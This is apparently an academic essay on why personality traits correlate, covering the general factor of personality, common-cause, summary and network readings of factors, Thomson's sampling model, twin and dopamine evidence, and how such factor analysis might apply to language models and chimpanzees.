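There are three main explanations for why the desirable traits correlate, and each leads to different predictions. Socially effective people may really be calmer, kinder and more reliable than others. People may instead differ in how favorably they describe themselves, which would raise or lower all their scores at once. Or blended traits may make the same behavior count toward two domain scores.

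| Explanation | Items in neutral words | Different people rate the same person | Blended traits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social effectiveness | Correlations remain | Raters agree on the general factor | Correlations remain |
| Favorable self-description | Correlations weaken | Raters disagree on it | Correlations remain |
| Blended traits | Correlations remain | Raters agree on it | Correlations disappear |

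More than one of these may be true, and most of the evidence fits a mixture.

### Rewording the items

Many questionnaire items describe people in flattering or unflattering terms. In 2009 Bäckström, Björklund and Larsson rewrote Big Five items in more neutral words, trying to keep their content, and the general factor became weaker. One would expect this if people differ in how favorably they describe themselves.

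In *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing*, Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues (2020) studied one kind of flattering content, competence. Some items describe how well a person does something ("Is efficient, gets things done"), while others describe only what the person does or likes ("Love large parties"). Students sorted the items of three well-known questionnaires and judged about half to be about competence. Individual students often disagreed, but their judgments were reliable when averaged over 30 students.

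The researchers then split each questionnaire into competence items and other items, using the students' judgments and their own, and reanalyzed existing answers, including those of 397,313 people to one questionnaire. The first component was larger for the competence items in every comparison. With the researchers' own sorting, it explained 28% of the variance in the NEO PI-R's competence items and 17% in its other items. However, the two sets covered different facets. In the largest data set, the competence set had relatively more conscientiousness and neuroticism items, so the sets differed in more than wording.

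Their next study avoided this. They took 100 Big Five items and wrote a partner for each, rewriting competence items as plain descriptions and vice versa. This produced a competence version and a non-competence version, each with 100 items covering the same traits. Two hundred students answered both. The first component of the five domain scores explained 45% of the variance in the competence version and 37% in the other. By the formula above, these figures correspond to average correlations of .31 and .21, so removing the competence wording lowered the average correlation by about a third.

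The first components of the two versions correlated .94, so the competence items had strengthened an existing factor rather than adding a new one. Bäckström and colleagues suggest that such items prompt some people to evaluate themselves instead of describing their behavior. The non-competence items are not neutral either (one from the BFI-2 is "Feels little sympathy for others"), so self-evaluation could also explain some of the remaining correlation.

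Proponents can interpret the same experiment differently. If the general factor is social effectiveness, questions about how well people do things should measure it better, and the factor should be stronger in the competence version. A further study of 201 people also fits this reading: the general factor of a questionnaire about competence at work correlated .84 with the general factor of personality. Rewording "handles stress well" in neutral terms may remove some of the effectiveness as well as the praise. Separating effectiveness from praise would require checking whether the competence items predict other people's judgments better than the neutral items do.

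Musek tried to remove favorable self-description statistically instead. He measured social desirability with a separate scale and calculated the correlations among the Big Five with scores on that scale held constant. The average correlation fell only from .23 to .20. The correlation between agreeableness and neuroticism changed most, from −.44 to −.34. But he argues that social desirability scales measure a personality trait more than a way of answering. If he is right, holding these scores constant does little to remove favorable self-description, so the small drop is not much evidence against favorable self-description as the cause of the correlations.

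### Ratings by different people

A better test compares what different people say about the same person. Suppose Anna rates herself as both kind and reliable. This could be because she is, or because she thinks well of herself. But if, across many people, self-ratings of kindness correlate with friends' ratings of reliability, people's opinions of themselves cannot be the whole explanation. These cross-rater correlations will be lower than the true correlation between the traits, because raters agree only partly. If the true correlation is .30 and both raters' scores correlate .70 with the true traits, the cross-rater correlation should be about .15 (.70 × .30 × .70).

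The main studies reached different conclusions. Biesanz and West (2004) combined ratings by participants, their peers and their parents, and found little correlation between the domains after separating out the effects specific to each kind of rater. DeYoung (2006) still found stability and plasticity. He also found weaker correlations with questionnaires made of single adjectives, on which raters agree less, than with those made of phrases, so the choice of questionnaire may partly explain the conflict.

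Anusic and colleagues (2009) built a model with the two metatraits and what Replication Index calls an evaluative bias or "halo" factor. This factor is a rater's general tendency to see a person in a good or bad light, and it affects all five domains. In this model, the metatraits can be real while the factor most like Musek's is a property of the rater.

Raters agree poorly on the general factor itself. Bäckström and colleagues cite a study of competence at work in which the general factors from self-ratings and peer ratings shared about 10% of their variance, a correlation of about .3, and they report that studies of the general factor of personality have found similarly weak agreement. Self-ratings and peer ratings of the separate domains agreed better in Soto and John's sample. If the general factor is social effectiveness, other people should be able to see it fairly well, so the low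 agreement counts somewhat against that interpretation. It doesn't refute it, because the correlation is clearly above zero. But agreement isn't always evidence of a trait, since friends may share an opinion of someone because they have talked about her or because they all like her.

Demetriou, Spanoudis and Golino (2018), in *gP for What is Common between Developing Intelligence and Personality*, defend the general factor against Bäckström's charge that questionnaires and modeling methods create it. In three studies of people aged 7 to 20, they looked for models without a general factor but could not eliminate it. They compare it to the Higgs particle, which physicists first assumed and later detected, but concede that their measures may have contributed to the finding. Their participants described their own personalities, so favorable self-description could have produced a general factor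 in all three studies, and repeating the result with the same kind of measure does little to rule this out.

### Blended traits

Ashton, Lee, Goldberg and de Vries (2009) argued that the domains themselves are independent and that their scores correlate because some facets blend two domains. For this explanation to work, most of these facets must count toward the desirable end of both domains. Responsibility is a plausible example, since it belongs to conscientiousness but also involves consideration for others.

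A few blends, or facets that load on more than one domain, are enough to make the scores of unrelated domains correlate. Suppose two unrelated domains have three facets each, and each facet loads .7 on its own domain only. The two total scores will correlate zero. If one facet in each domain also loads .4 on the other domain, the total scores will correlate .28, which happens to be the correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness in Soto and John's Internet sample.

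Blending fits the uneven facet correlations described in the previous section. It can also explain why DeYoung's domains still correlated across raters, since several people can notice the same blended behavior. But it explains the experiment on competence wording less well. Both versions had the same traits, so blending alone gives no obvious reason for a difference between them, unless the rewriting introduced new blends.

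Blending explains the correlations between scores, but it doesn't explain why same-signed blends are so common. If traits combined at random, a facet that made people kinder but less reliable would be as likely as one that made them kinder and more reliable, and the effects would cancel. Perhaps people coin more words for consistently good or consistently bad characters, in which case the imbalance comes from language. Or perhaps a common cause produces both kindness and reliability, which would bring back something like the general factor.

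### Life outcomes and twin studies

If the factor is social effectiveness, high scorers should do better in life. Musek cites studies in which they were more popular, performed better at work and committed fewer delinquent acts. The scores are therefore related to something outside the questionnaire, which pure response bias would not easily explain. The studies are weaker evidence for a single underlying trait, because someone's score on the general factor is a weighted sum of the five domains. If agreeable people are more popular and conscientious people work harder, the sum will predict both popularity and performance even if the domains have nothing in common. Proponents would need to show that the part the domains share predicts success.

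The proposed biology does little to support the general factor. According to The Psychologist, Musek suggested that high scorers have low levels of serotonin functioning and high levels of dopamine functioning. DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins had linked serotonin to higher stability, which seems to conflict with Musek's suggestion because stability is part of the general factor. Muncer disputes the evolutionary argument for the factor, objecting that different traits are useful in different environments, so selection need not favor the same end of every trait. He adds that women tend to score higher than men on both agreeableness and neuroticism, which would be odd if selection had acted on a single factor that combines agreeableness with low neuroticism.

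In the most recent large twin study, Waaktaar and colleagues recruited from all twins born in Norway between 1988 and 1994 and analyzed 1,538 pairs. The twins filled in questionnaires up to three times between the ages of 12 and 22, with eight items for each domain. They report that the general factor explained 44% of the variance in the five domain scores, although the loadings they list imply about 31%.

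Identical twins' general factor scores correlated about twice as strongly as those of fraternal twins. Since identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, this suggests that genes matter and that growing up in the same home has little effect. Waaktaar and colleagues estimated the heritability at 49% to 53%, depending on the occasion. Musek cites an earlier estimate of 82% by Rushton and colleagues. The scores were also stable, correlating at .64 between the first and last occasions, about four years apart.

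They also constructed a general factor of mental health problems from the twins' reports of symptoms such as depression, anxiety and substance abuse. At each measurement, it correlated between −.44 and −.51 with the general factor of personality, and the two factors shared about a quarter of their genetic variance. Changes in one did not usefully predict later changes in the other. The correlation fits the idea that the general factor of personality reflects social effectiveness, but it may also arise because people who describe their personality favorably report fewer symptoms.

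Proponents often treat heritability as evidence that the general factor is real, but almost any combination of heritable traits is heritable. If five unrelated traits are each 50% heritable, so is their sum. The habit of describing oneself favorably could also be heritable and stable. Stronger evidence would be that one twin's agreeableness, rated by one person, predicts the other twin's conscientiousness, rated by someone else, and predicts it better in identical than in fraternal twins. Waaktaar and colleagues had only self-reports, so they could not test this.

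## Whether a factor is a cause, a summary or a network

Twin studies could not settle whether the general factor of personality is a single trait or just a sum of several. The same doubt applies to conscientiousness, stability and every other factor in the hierarchy. A factor may be a common cause of the traits that load on it, or only a summary of them. The traits may also influence one another, so that they rise and fall together without a common cause. All three possibilities can produce exactly the same correlations, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when someone changes one of the traits.

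### Three readings of a factor

On the common-cause reading, people differ in conscientiousness whether or not anyone measures it, and this difference makes some people tidier and more productive. The equation x = Λf + ε then describes how the factor f produces the scores x. Among people with the same conscientiousness, tidiness should no longer correlate with productivity, because the factor was the only reason for the correlation. Psychologists call such models reflective, because the scores reflect the factor.

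Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that the factor model makes little sense unless the factor is real and causes people's responses to the items. A psychologist who estimates that John is more intelligent than Jane accepts that the estimate may be wrong, but it can be wrong only if John and Jane have true levels of intelligence. And if the factor were only a weighted sum of items, every new set of items would define a new factor, so it would be pointless to give two people different questions to measure the same trait, as computerized adaptive tests do.

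These arguments show what users of the model assume, but they don't show that the assumption is true. Borsboom and colleagues say that a good fit does not prove that a factor exists. For example, if people toss coins and a researcher treats the results as answers to a test, the data fit a standard model of ability perfectly. A five-factor model also implies the same correlations as a model with six types of people and no differences of degree, so the correlations behind the Big Five cannot rule out a "Big Six" typology.

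Some psychologists distrust unobserved causes. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) criticizes Revelle for comparing such causes to the Easter bunny, and calls this distrust "latent variable phobia". The criticism is reasonable, since physicists accept electrons without seeing them. But they have evidence for electrons from many kinds of experiment, while the only evidence for a personality factor is often the correlations that suggested it.

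In the summary reading, the parts determine the factor. Socioeconomic status, for example, is a combination of income, education and neighborhood. A raise increases someone's status, but status is not a separate thing that could increase their salary. Psychologists call such models formative. The parts of a summary need not correlate, and a summary can still be useful, for instance in predicting health. Borsboom (2006) points out that principal components are summaries in this sense, because they are weighted sums of test scores. If the Big Five are principal components, they cannot cause anyone's answers, because they are calculated from those answers.

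Angélique Cramer and colleagues proposed the network reading of personality in 2012. On this reading, someone who likes company goes to more parties, gets practice at starting conversations there, and so comes to like company more. "Extraversion" is a name for a group of traits that sustain one another. Wilt and colleagues (2012) quote a comparison with a flock, which emerges from the coordinated behavior of its birds, in their commentary on the proposal. Fried (2017) describes network models as having no latent variable and allowing items to cause one another over time.

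### What should happen after a change

Suppose that liking company, going to parties and starting conversations all correlate .50 with one another. Each reading can account for this.

If extraversion is a common cause of the three traits, each trait loads .71 on it, which gives a correlation of .50 between any two of them (.71 × .71 = .50). Raising a person's extraversion by one standard deviation should raise each trait by .71 of a standard deviation. Paying her to go to parties should not change the other two traits, because party-going is only an effect of extraversion.

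If extraversion is the average of the three traits, paying her to go to parties raises the average without changing the other two traits. The average can change only if a trait changes. An instruction to raise her extraversion by one point is also ambiguous, since she could gain one point on every trait or three points on party-going alone.

For the network, suppose each trait depends on the other two with a strength of .2, plus independent influences of its own:

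x₁ = .2(x₂ + x₃) + e₁

and likewise for x₂ and x₃. Once these influences settle, the traits correlate .50, and a single factor with loadings of .71 fits perfectly although the model contains no such factor. If someone now holds party-going one standard deviation higher, each of the other traits rises by .25 of a standard deviation. Party-going directly contributes .20 of this, and the other two traits add .05 by pushing each other up.

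| Reading | Someone changes the factor | Someone changes one indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | All indicators change in proportion to their loadings | The factor and the other indicators stay the same |
| Summary | Only possible by changing indicators, so the result depends on which ones | The summary changes, but the other indicators stay the same |
| Network | There is no factor to change | Connected indicators change too, the closest ones most |

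These predictions are hard to test in people because most interventions change several things at once. Paying someone to go to parties may also improve her mood, and the better mood could explain any rise in the other traits. It is therefore easier to test for a common cause by checking whether traits change in proportion to their loadings. In Soto and John's data, organization and responsibility had similar loadings on conscientiousness, so a program that raised conscientiousness itself should improve both about equally. A program that only made people tidier would have changed something narrower. Experimenters have more control over a language model because they can alter its activations directly.

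It also matters whether someone changes a trait or only a questionnaire answer. Under any of the three readings, coaching a job applicant to tick "I keep things neat" should not make her more productive.

### Thomson's sampling model

Correlations can also arise because two measures draw on some of the same causes, even if no cause affects all the measures. Spearman explained the correlations between mental tests by a general factor of intelligence. According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), Godfrey Thomson realized as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. He imagined that the mind has a great many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random sample of them.

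Suppose there are 1,000 independent elements, each with a variance of 1 across people, and that a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. Each test uses a random fraction p = .3, or 300 elements, so its variance is 300. The second of two tests also uses about 30% of the first test's 300 elements, so they share about 90. Only the shared elements make the scores vary together, so the covariance is 90. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

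r = p²N / pN = p = 90/300 = .30

The number of elements, N, cancels out of the correlation. Every pair of tests correlates at about .30, so a one-factor model with loadings of √.30 = .55 fits. If one test uses 20% of 1,000 elements and another uses 50%, they share about 100 elements and correlate at 100 / √(200 × 500) = .32. This equals √.2 × √.5, so tests that use different fractions of the elements also fit a single factor, with each test's loading equal to the square root of its fraction.

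With ten such tests at p = .3, the general factor looks strong. It accounts for 30/37 = .81 of the variance in total scores (its ωh), above the average of .73 that Revelle and Wilt found for real ability tests. Yet the chance that all ten tests use a given element is .3¹⁰, about six in a million, so almost certainly none of the 1,000 elements affects every test.

The fit depends on having many elements. With 1,000, the number that two tests share varies a little by chance, and most correlations fall between .26 and .34. With only 100, most would fall between about .16 and .44, and a single factor would fit poorly in a large sample. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of notes on the subject, considers whether the geometry of the scores could tell the two models apart, but points out that the factor model also allows for noise, so its scores would not fall exactly on a plane either.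 *Measuring mental capacity*, a later study of the two models, calls them statistically indistinguishable but says they interpret how the brain works in radically different ways.

Tredoux (2025) says in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson's model reduces to a restatement of Spearman's ideas and that Thomson himself did not offer it as an accurate description of the mind. The algebra partly supports him. A person's total across all 1,000 elements correlates .55 with every test, and among people with the same total, the tests no longer correlate. The total therefore accounts for the correlations as fully as Spearman's factor does.

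But the two models still predict different effects from interventions. In Thomson's model, the total is a summary, and changing one element changes only the 30% or so of tests that use it. About 9% of the elements would change both tests in a given pair. Raising every score would therefore require changing many elements, whereas in Spearman's model raising the single factor would be enough.

In personality, the elements could be genes, habits or experiences, and each item could draw on a sample of them. Separate domains would require separate pools of elements, with conscientiousness items drawing mostly on one pool and extraversion items on another. Thomson's model does not explain why there would be five pools. It also assumes that each element affects all the tests that use it in the same direction. This is plausible for abilities, because a good memory seldom makes anyone worse at a test.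 But in personality, a habit of speaking frankly might make someone seem more honest and less polite. If the directions of these effects were random, the correlations between items would average zero.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

Nearly all evidence for the Big Five comes from comparing many people, often on a single occasion. A factor found this way need not describe how any one person changes over time. In this example, three people rate their sociability and then how hard they worked, from 1 to 9, on each of three days.

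| Person | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Ben | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Carla | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

Each day, the more sociable people also work more, with a correlation of 1 across people. A researcher might call the factor "energy". But for each person, the correlation across days is −1, perhaps because an evening with friends leaves less time for work. So although sociable people work more than others, encouraging Ann to be more sociable would probably make her work less.

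Real data are less extreme but can mislead in the same way. Suppose stable differences between people account for 80% of the variance in each of two trait scores and correlate .50, while daily fluctuations account for the other 20% and correlate −.50. A survey on a single day would give a correlation of .8 × .50 − .2 × .50 = .30, which would not show that people tend to score lower than usual on one trait on days when they score higher than usual on the other.

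Borsboom and colleagues describe a simulation by Peter Molenaar and colleagues that illustrates this for whole factor structures. Each simulated person followed a different model, one with a single factor, another with two, and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the data from any single occasion excellently, even if most of the people had some other structure. Borsboom and colleagues also cite a 1998 study by Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf that found substantial differences between the five-factor structure across people and the structures within individuals.

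Height works differently, because variation within a person has the same effects as variation between people. Einstein could have reached a higher shelf by wearing platform shoes, just as a taller person could reach it without them. Nobody has shown that intelligence works this way. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. This account includes memory and insight but not intelligence. Two equally intelligent people may fail the same item for different reasons, one because he cannot remember the pattern and the other because he cannot rotate a shape in his mind.

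Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a factor can cause differences between people without being a cause within any of them, partly because a person's position on the factor is a constant in the model, and a constant cannot be a cause. That last step seems too strong. Ann's genes are the same on Monday and Wednesday, but she might have been more sociable if she had been born with different ones. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within the person. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), credits him with clearly spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. Borsboom and colleagues' more modest claim holds either way. However often researchers replicate a factor by comparing people, they have not shown that it produces any one person's behavior.

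Researchers mostly don't know which traits have the same structure across people as within one person over time. Borsboom and colleagues think moods might, because an anxious day may differ from a calm day much as an anxious person differs from a calm person. Distress might have one dimension in some people and several in others. A perfectly stable trait would have no structure over time, since only errors would vary. Researchers can study a trait's structure over time by factor-analyzing one person's answers over many days, a method Raymond Cattell used in the 1950s. But even if the two structures matched, either a common cause or a network could have produced them, because answers over time show only how a person's states vary together.

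This limits what the common-cause reading predicts. The claim that raising Ann's extraversion will raise all its facets is about change within one person. A study that compares people supports it only if differences between people work the same way as changes within Ann.

### What genes can show

Biological evidence might help show whether factors have real causes, since genes come before behavior and do not depend on how a questionnaire is worded. Twin studies establish that differences in personality are partly genetic at every level of the hierarchy, down to single items. The heritability of conscientiousness therefore cannot show that genes act at the level of conscientiousness.

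Twin studies can go further by estimating how much of the correlation between facets is due to genes. Suppose genes account for half the variance in conscientiousness, and anything that affects its facets jointly does so through conscientiousness. Two facets with loadings of .7 and .8 would then correlate .56, and genes should account for half of this, or .28. The same split should hold for every other pair of facets, because their correlations all come from the same factor. If genes explained most of one pair's correlation and little of another's, the single-cause model would be wrong.

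The available results favor something more complicated than a single cause for each domain. The twin study that led DeYoung and colleagues to look for aspects suggested two genetic factors for the six facets of each domain, where a single common cause would produce one. Someone who believes in common causes can reasonably reply that the causes lie one level lower, so that industriousness and orderliness are causes and conscientiousness is only their overlap. But this gives up the claim that each domain has a single cause, and it doesn't explain the large correlation between the two aspects.

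*The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer's disease* (Bednorz and Religa, 2026) reports that large studies have associated neuroticism with hundreds of places in the genome, whose functions include nerve cell growth and dopamine and serotonin signaling. The effects of single variants must be tiny. If 500 variants contributed equally and together explained half the variance in neuroticism, each would explain 0.1% and correlate only .03 with the trait. The paper also mentions studies that linked neuroticism to a single serotonin transporter gene, but one variant is unlikely to explain much of a trait with so many influences.

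Hundreds of small genetic effects may resemble Thomson's elements, with each facet drawing on a sample of them. They are also consistent with a common cause, because many genes could affect one brain system, which then affects all the facets. A network could produce a similar result. In the three-trait network above, a gene that acts directly only on party-going would also be associated with liking company and starting conversations, though only a quarter as strongly. A researcher who saw only these associations might conclude that it was a gene for extraversion.

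To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare each genetic variant's effects across facets. If all the variants act through one common cause, their effects on the facets should follow the same proportions, set by the loadings. In a network, a variant should most strongly affect the trait it acts on directly, and in a sampling model each variant should affect its own selection of facets. Bednorz and Religa report that anxiety, depression, impulsivity and vulnerability, all facets of neuroticism, have partly distinct genetics. This is evidence against the idea that genes affect the facets only through neuroticism, but it is weak evidence against a common cause that acts alongside narrower ones, because the hierarchical model already allows each facet to have its own influences.

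### Dopamine and plasticity

Wilt and colleagues agree with Cramer and colleagues that psychologists should not mistake a statistical factor for a real thing. But they object that Cramer and colleagues discuss only genes and ignore theories that place the causes of traits in the nervous system, between genes and behavior. Such a theory starts from a brain system with known functions and predicts which traits the system should influence, rather than starting from the factor and assuming that it must be real.

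DeYoung (2013), in *The neuromodulator of exploration*, offers a theory of this kind for plasticity, the metatrait that combines extraversion and openness. The theory concerns dopamine, a chemical that a fairly small number of cells in the midbrain release across large parts of the brain. DeYoung divides these cells into two groups. Value-coding cells respond to signs of a specific reward, such as food or praise, and he relates them mainly to extraversion. Salience-coding cells drive the search for information, and he relates them mainly to openness. The overall level of dopamine affects both groups, and he proposes that differences in this level underlie plasticity.

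According to DeYoung, the common function is exploration, which he defines as behavior or thought motivated by the possible rewards of uncertainty. An unexpected event may bring harm, so it causes anxiety, but it may also bring an opportunity or useful information. He uses an evolutionary argument to explain why so many effects of dopamine would share one function. Anything that changes how much dopamine the body makes, such as a gene or a diet, tends to affect every branch of the system. If the branches had conflicting functions, such changes would make them work against each other, so evolution would probably have kept their functions compatible. He calls this preliminary evidence that a shared function is likely.

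DeYoung also cites experiments in which information works as a reward. When people saw the answers to trivia questions, those who had been more curious about an answer showed more activity in a reward-related part of the brain. In another study, people gave up limited resources to learn answers. Monkeys prefer to know in advance what reward is coming, and their dopamine cells' activity tracks this preference. These results make it plausible that curiosity and the pursuit of other rewards use the same system. They do not show that differences in this system explain why more extraverted people tend to be more open, since a process everyone shares need not be what makes people differ.

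The correlation to be explained is also small, only .20 in Soto and John's Internet sample. If dopamine alone caused it and affected both domains equally, dopamine would explain 20% of the variance in each. DeYoung also links dopamine to many other traits, including aggression, which questionnaires usually place under low agreeableness, and achievement striving, which they usually place under conscientiousness. He connects these traits to plasticity or its parts, but a cause that affects so many traits might not match the plasticity factor closely. Dopamine could cause personality differences even if plasticity described its effects poorly.

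Brain measurements give the other domains some support. Bednorz and Religa link conscientiousness to larger volume in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, and neuroticism to stronger responses to threat in areas such as the amygdala. Citing one source, they list the same brain regions for agreeableness and conscientiousness, which might suggest a shared basis for stability, but they list different regions for neuroticism, the remaining part of stability. Behavior depends on the brain whether a factor is a cause, a summary or a network, so some correlation with brain measurements is unsurprising. Years of planning could also change the brain areas that planning uses, in which case the trait would have caused the brain difference.

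Drugs provide a better test because an experimenter decides who receives them. Bednorz and Religa mention studies in which people's response to a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor depended on their agentic extraversion, the assertive and ambitious side of the domain. This supports the link between dopamine and extraversion. To test DeYoung's account of plasticity, a study would have to produce a lasting change in overall dopamine and measure both extraversion and openness. If dopamine is their common cause, both should change, while a drug that affected only the value-coding cells should mainly change extraversion.

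A supporter of the network reading could explain a joint change differently. Dopamine might make people more outgoing, and the new people they meet might then introduce them to new ideas. In that case openness should rise later than extraversion, and only a little in people who have no chance to meet anyone new.

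## What counts as an individual when the subject is a language model

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each individual and a column for each item or trait. In a study of people, each row is a person. In a study of language models, a row could be a whole model, one run of a model, a character a model plays, or a retrained version of a model. A correlation between two traits means something different in each case.

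### Four populations

| Each row is | A correlation between kindness and reliability means | Closest human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | Kinder models tend to be more reliable | Different people, many of them related |
| One run of the same model | When the model is kinder than usual, it is also more reliable than usual | One person on different days |
| A persona prompted in one model | When the model plays a kind character, it tends to make the character reliable | The characters of one novelist |
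| A retrained variant of one model | Training that makes the model kinder also makes it more reliable | Identical twins with different upbringings |

Correlations between traits across models can differ from those within a single model. Suppose developers who want cautious models also tend to want brief ones. Caution and brevity will then correlate positively across models, but training any one model to be more cautious may make it wordier, because it will add warnings.

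Comparing different models most closely resembles an ordinary personality study. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 300 questionnaire items to 25 models, 30 times each. His main analysis used 15 runs of each model, or 375 rows, but he weighted each row by 1/15 so that the sample counted as 25 individuals. Treating the rows as 375 individuals would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

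Runs of a single model can reveal correlations only if something connects the answers within a run. If a researcher asks each question in a fresh conversation, the answers labeled "run 7" are no more related to one another than to those labeled "run 8", so the expected correlation between any two items is zero. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found this for one model's errors on test questions. The errors showed no structure across questions when Ali drew each answer independently, but they did when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

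People differ from language models in that a mood can affect everything someone does in a day. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), stable differences between people typically account for only 20% to 40% of the variation in Big Five behavior from moment to moment. To get an effect similar to a mood's in a model, a researcher has to ask all the questions in one conversation, so that earlier answers can influence later ones.

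When each individual is a persona, the correlations show which traits the model combines when it plays a character, and they depend on who wrote the personas. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) reports a factor analysis of simulated people's answers that found ten factors for one set of personas and eight for another. The influence of a persona also depends on what the researcher measures. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reports, while the choice of model explained 0.3%. The persona's share was high partly by design, since the personas differed in how intensely they were supposed to show a trait. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which measured features of the characters' language, the persona explained about half of the variance in the most consistent model and 17% in the least consistent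 one.

Retrained variants come closest to testing the predictions in the previous section, because someone deliberately changes one trait and measures the others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to raise each of 24 traits in three models, using up to four methods per model and 240 runs in total. Two methods, instructions and examples in the prompt, only create personas. The other two change the weights, either by training the model on 50 sample answers or by rewarding answers that show the trait. Since all variants of a model start with identical weights, the differences between them must come from the training. But the researchers' list of traits determines how the variants differ, so including more malevolent traits could make a factor running from good to bad look more important.

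### How models differ from a sample of people

Models are not independent cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models from a leaderboard of 71. When both models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of .77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate between .1 and .3.

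These studies measured errors, not traits. Similarity within model families can create misleading correlations between traits. Suppose one company's ten models are all warm and wordy, and another company's ten are all cool and terse. Warmth and wordiness will correlate strongly across the 20 models, but the researcher has effectively observed only two companies. A quality that all models share cannot create such a correlation, because it does not vary.

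Researchers who compare related languages face the same difficulty, known as Galton's problem. *Semantics drives analogical change in Germanic strong verb paradigms* (2025) deals with it by including the languages' family tree in the statistical model. Something similar may be possible for language models. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) built family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models from the similarity of their outputs, and the trees matched the known relationships fairly well.

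Contreras used a simpler check, repeating his factor analysis 17 times and leaving out a different developer each time. At least 90% of the items stayed on their original factors. But without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor had a congruence of only .61 with the original, so it depended heavily on a single developer's models.

Samples of models are also small. With 25 independent models, a correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.11 to .62, while with 1,000 people the interval would be .24 to .36. Researchers can find more models, since one public leaderboard lists over 2,000, but adding close relatives narrows the interval much less than adding the same number of independent models.

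Another difference is that developers choose many of their models' traits, so traits may correlate only because developers wanted both at the same time. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that newer models state plans more often (r = .42 with release date) and sound less as if they are working with the reader (r = −.68). If release date were the only link between these traits, they would correlate at −.29 (.42 × −.68). A researcher might mistake this correlation for a conflict between planning and cooperation inside the models, when it only reflects a change in how companies train them.

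However, developers do not choose every trait. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes post-training as picking one character from an enormous cast, but admits that even the people shaping this character do not fully know who it is. A trait they choose may bring others that nobody chose. These connections would be interesting, and the best way to find them is to change one trait in an existing model and see which others change, because comparisons of finished products mix the connections with the developers' preferences.

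Models also have no genes and no childhood, so theories that trace plasticity to dopamine, or a general factor to natural selection, cannot explain why a model's traits correlate. If models turned out to have the same metatraits as people, the cause would have to be something else, such as the text they learned from. The lack of heredity is less of a problem for experiments, because a researcher can copy a model exactly, train each copy differently and repeat the procedure. This comparison is better controlled than any twin study.

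### One network, many characters

A person has one body and one history, but a single set of weights can produce a patient teacher in one conversation and a con artist in the next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a questionnaire given without persona instructions measures the Assistant, not the full range of characters the model can simulate.

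Philosophers also disagree about which entity, if any, has a language model's beliefs and desires. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. The hardware is a poor candidate because successive parts of a conversation may run on servers in different cities, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. David Chalmers rules out the model as a whole, partly because its behavior varies so much between contexts. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates are the model as it runs in a single conversation and two units they define partly by persona. They point out that a model carries forward far more internal information within a conversation than the transcript contains.

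Researchers can use factor analysis without settling what counts as an individual, as long as their units differ from one another and can be measured more than once. All the candidates in the table above could meet that condition, whether or not any of them has a mind. But a conclusion about one kind of unit may not hold for another. If kindness and reliability correlate across 25 Assistants, they may still be unrelated across the characters that any one of the 25 models can play.

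### The precedent of chimpanzees

Psychologists have already applied human trait models to animals that cannot fill in a questionnaire. In *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Latzman, Hopkins and colleagues (2014) used ratings of 174 chimpanzees at a research center. Raters had scored each animal from 1 to 7 on 43 adjectives, such as "playful" and "stingy". The researchers used Goldberg's top-down method to extract two to five factors.

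The two-factor solution resembled the human metatraits. Aggression (.86), bullying (.84) and recklessness (.81) had the highest loadings on one factor, which the researchers interpreted as low stability. Sociability (.75), inquisitiveness (.71) and playfulness (.67) loaded on the other, which they compared to plasticity. But "depressed" had a loading of −.79 on plasticity and almost none on stability, although human questionnaires usually count it as neuroticism, which is part of stability. The five-factor solution had no neuroticism factor. Fearful and timid animals instead scored low on dominance, which is not one of the Big Five. Latzman and colleagues did not look for a single factor above the metatraits, but they cite a 2011 study by Weiss, Adams and Johnson that found no evidence of one in chimpanzees, orangutans or rhesus macaques.

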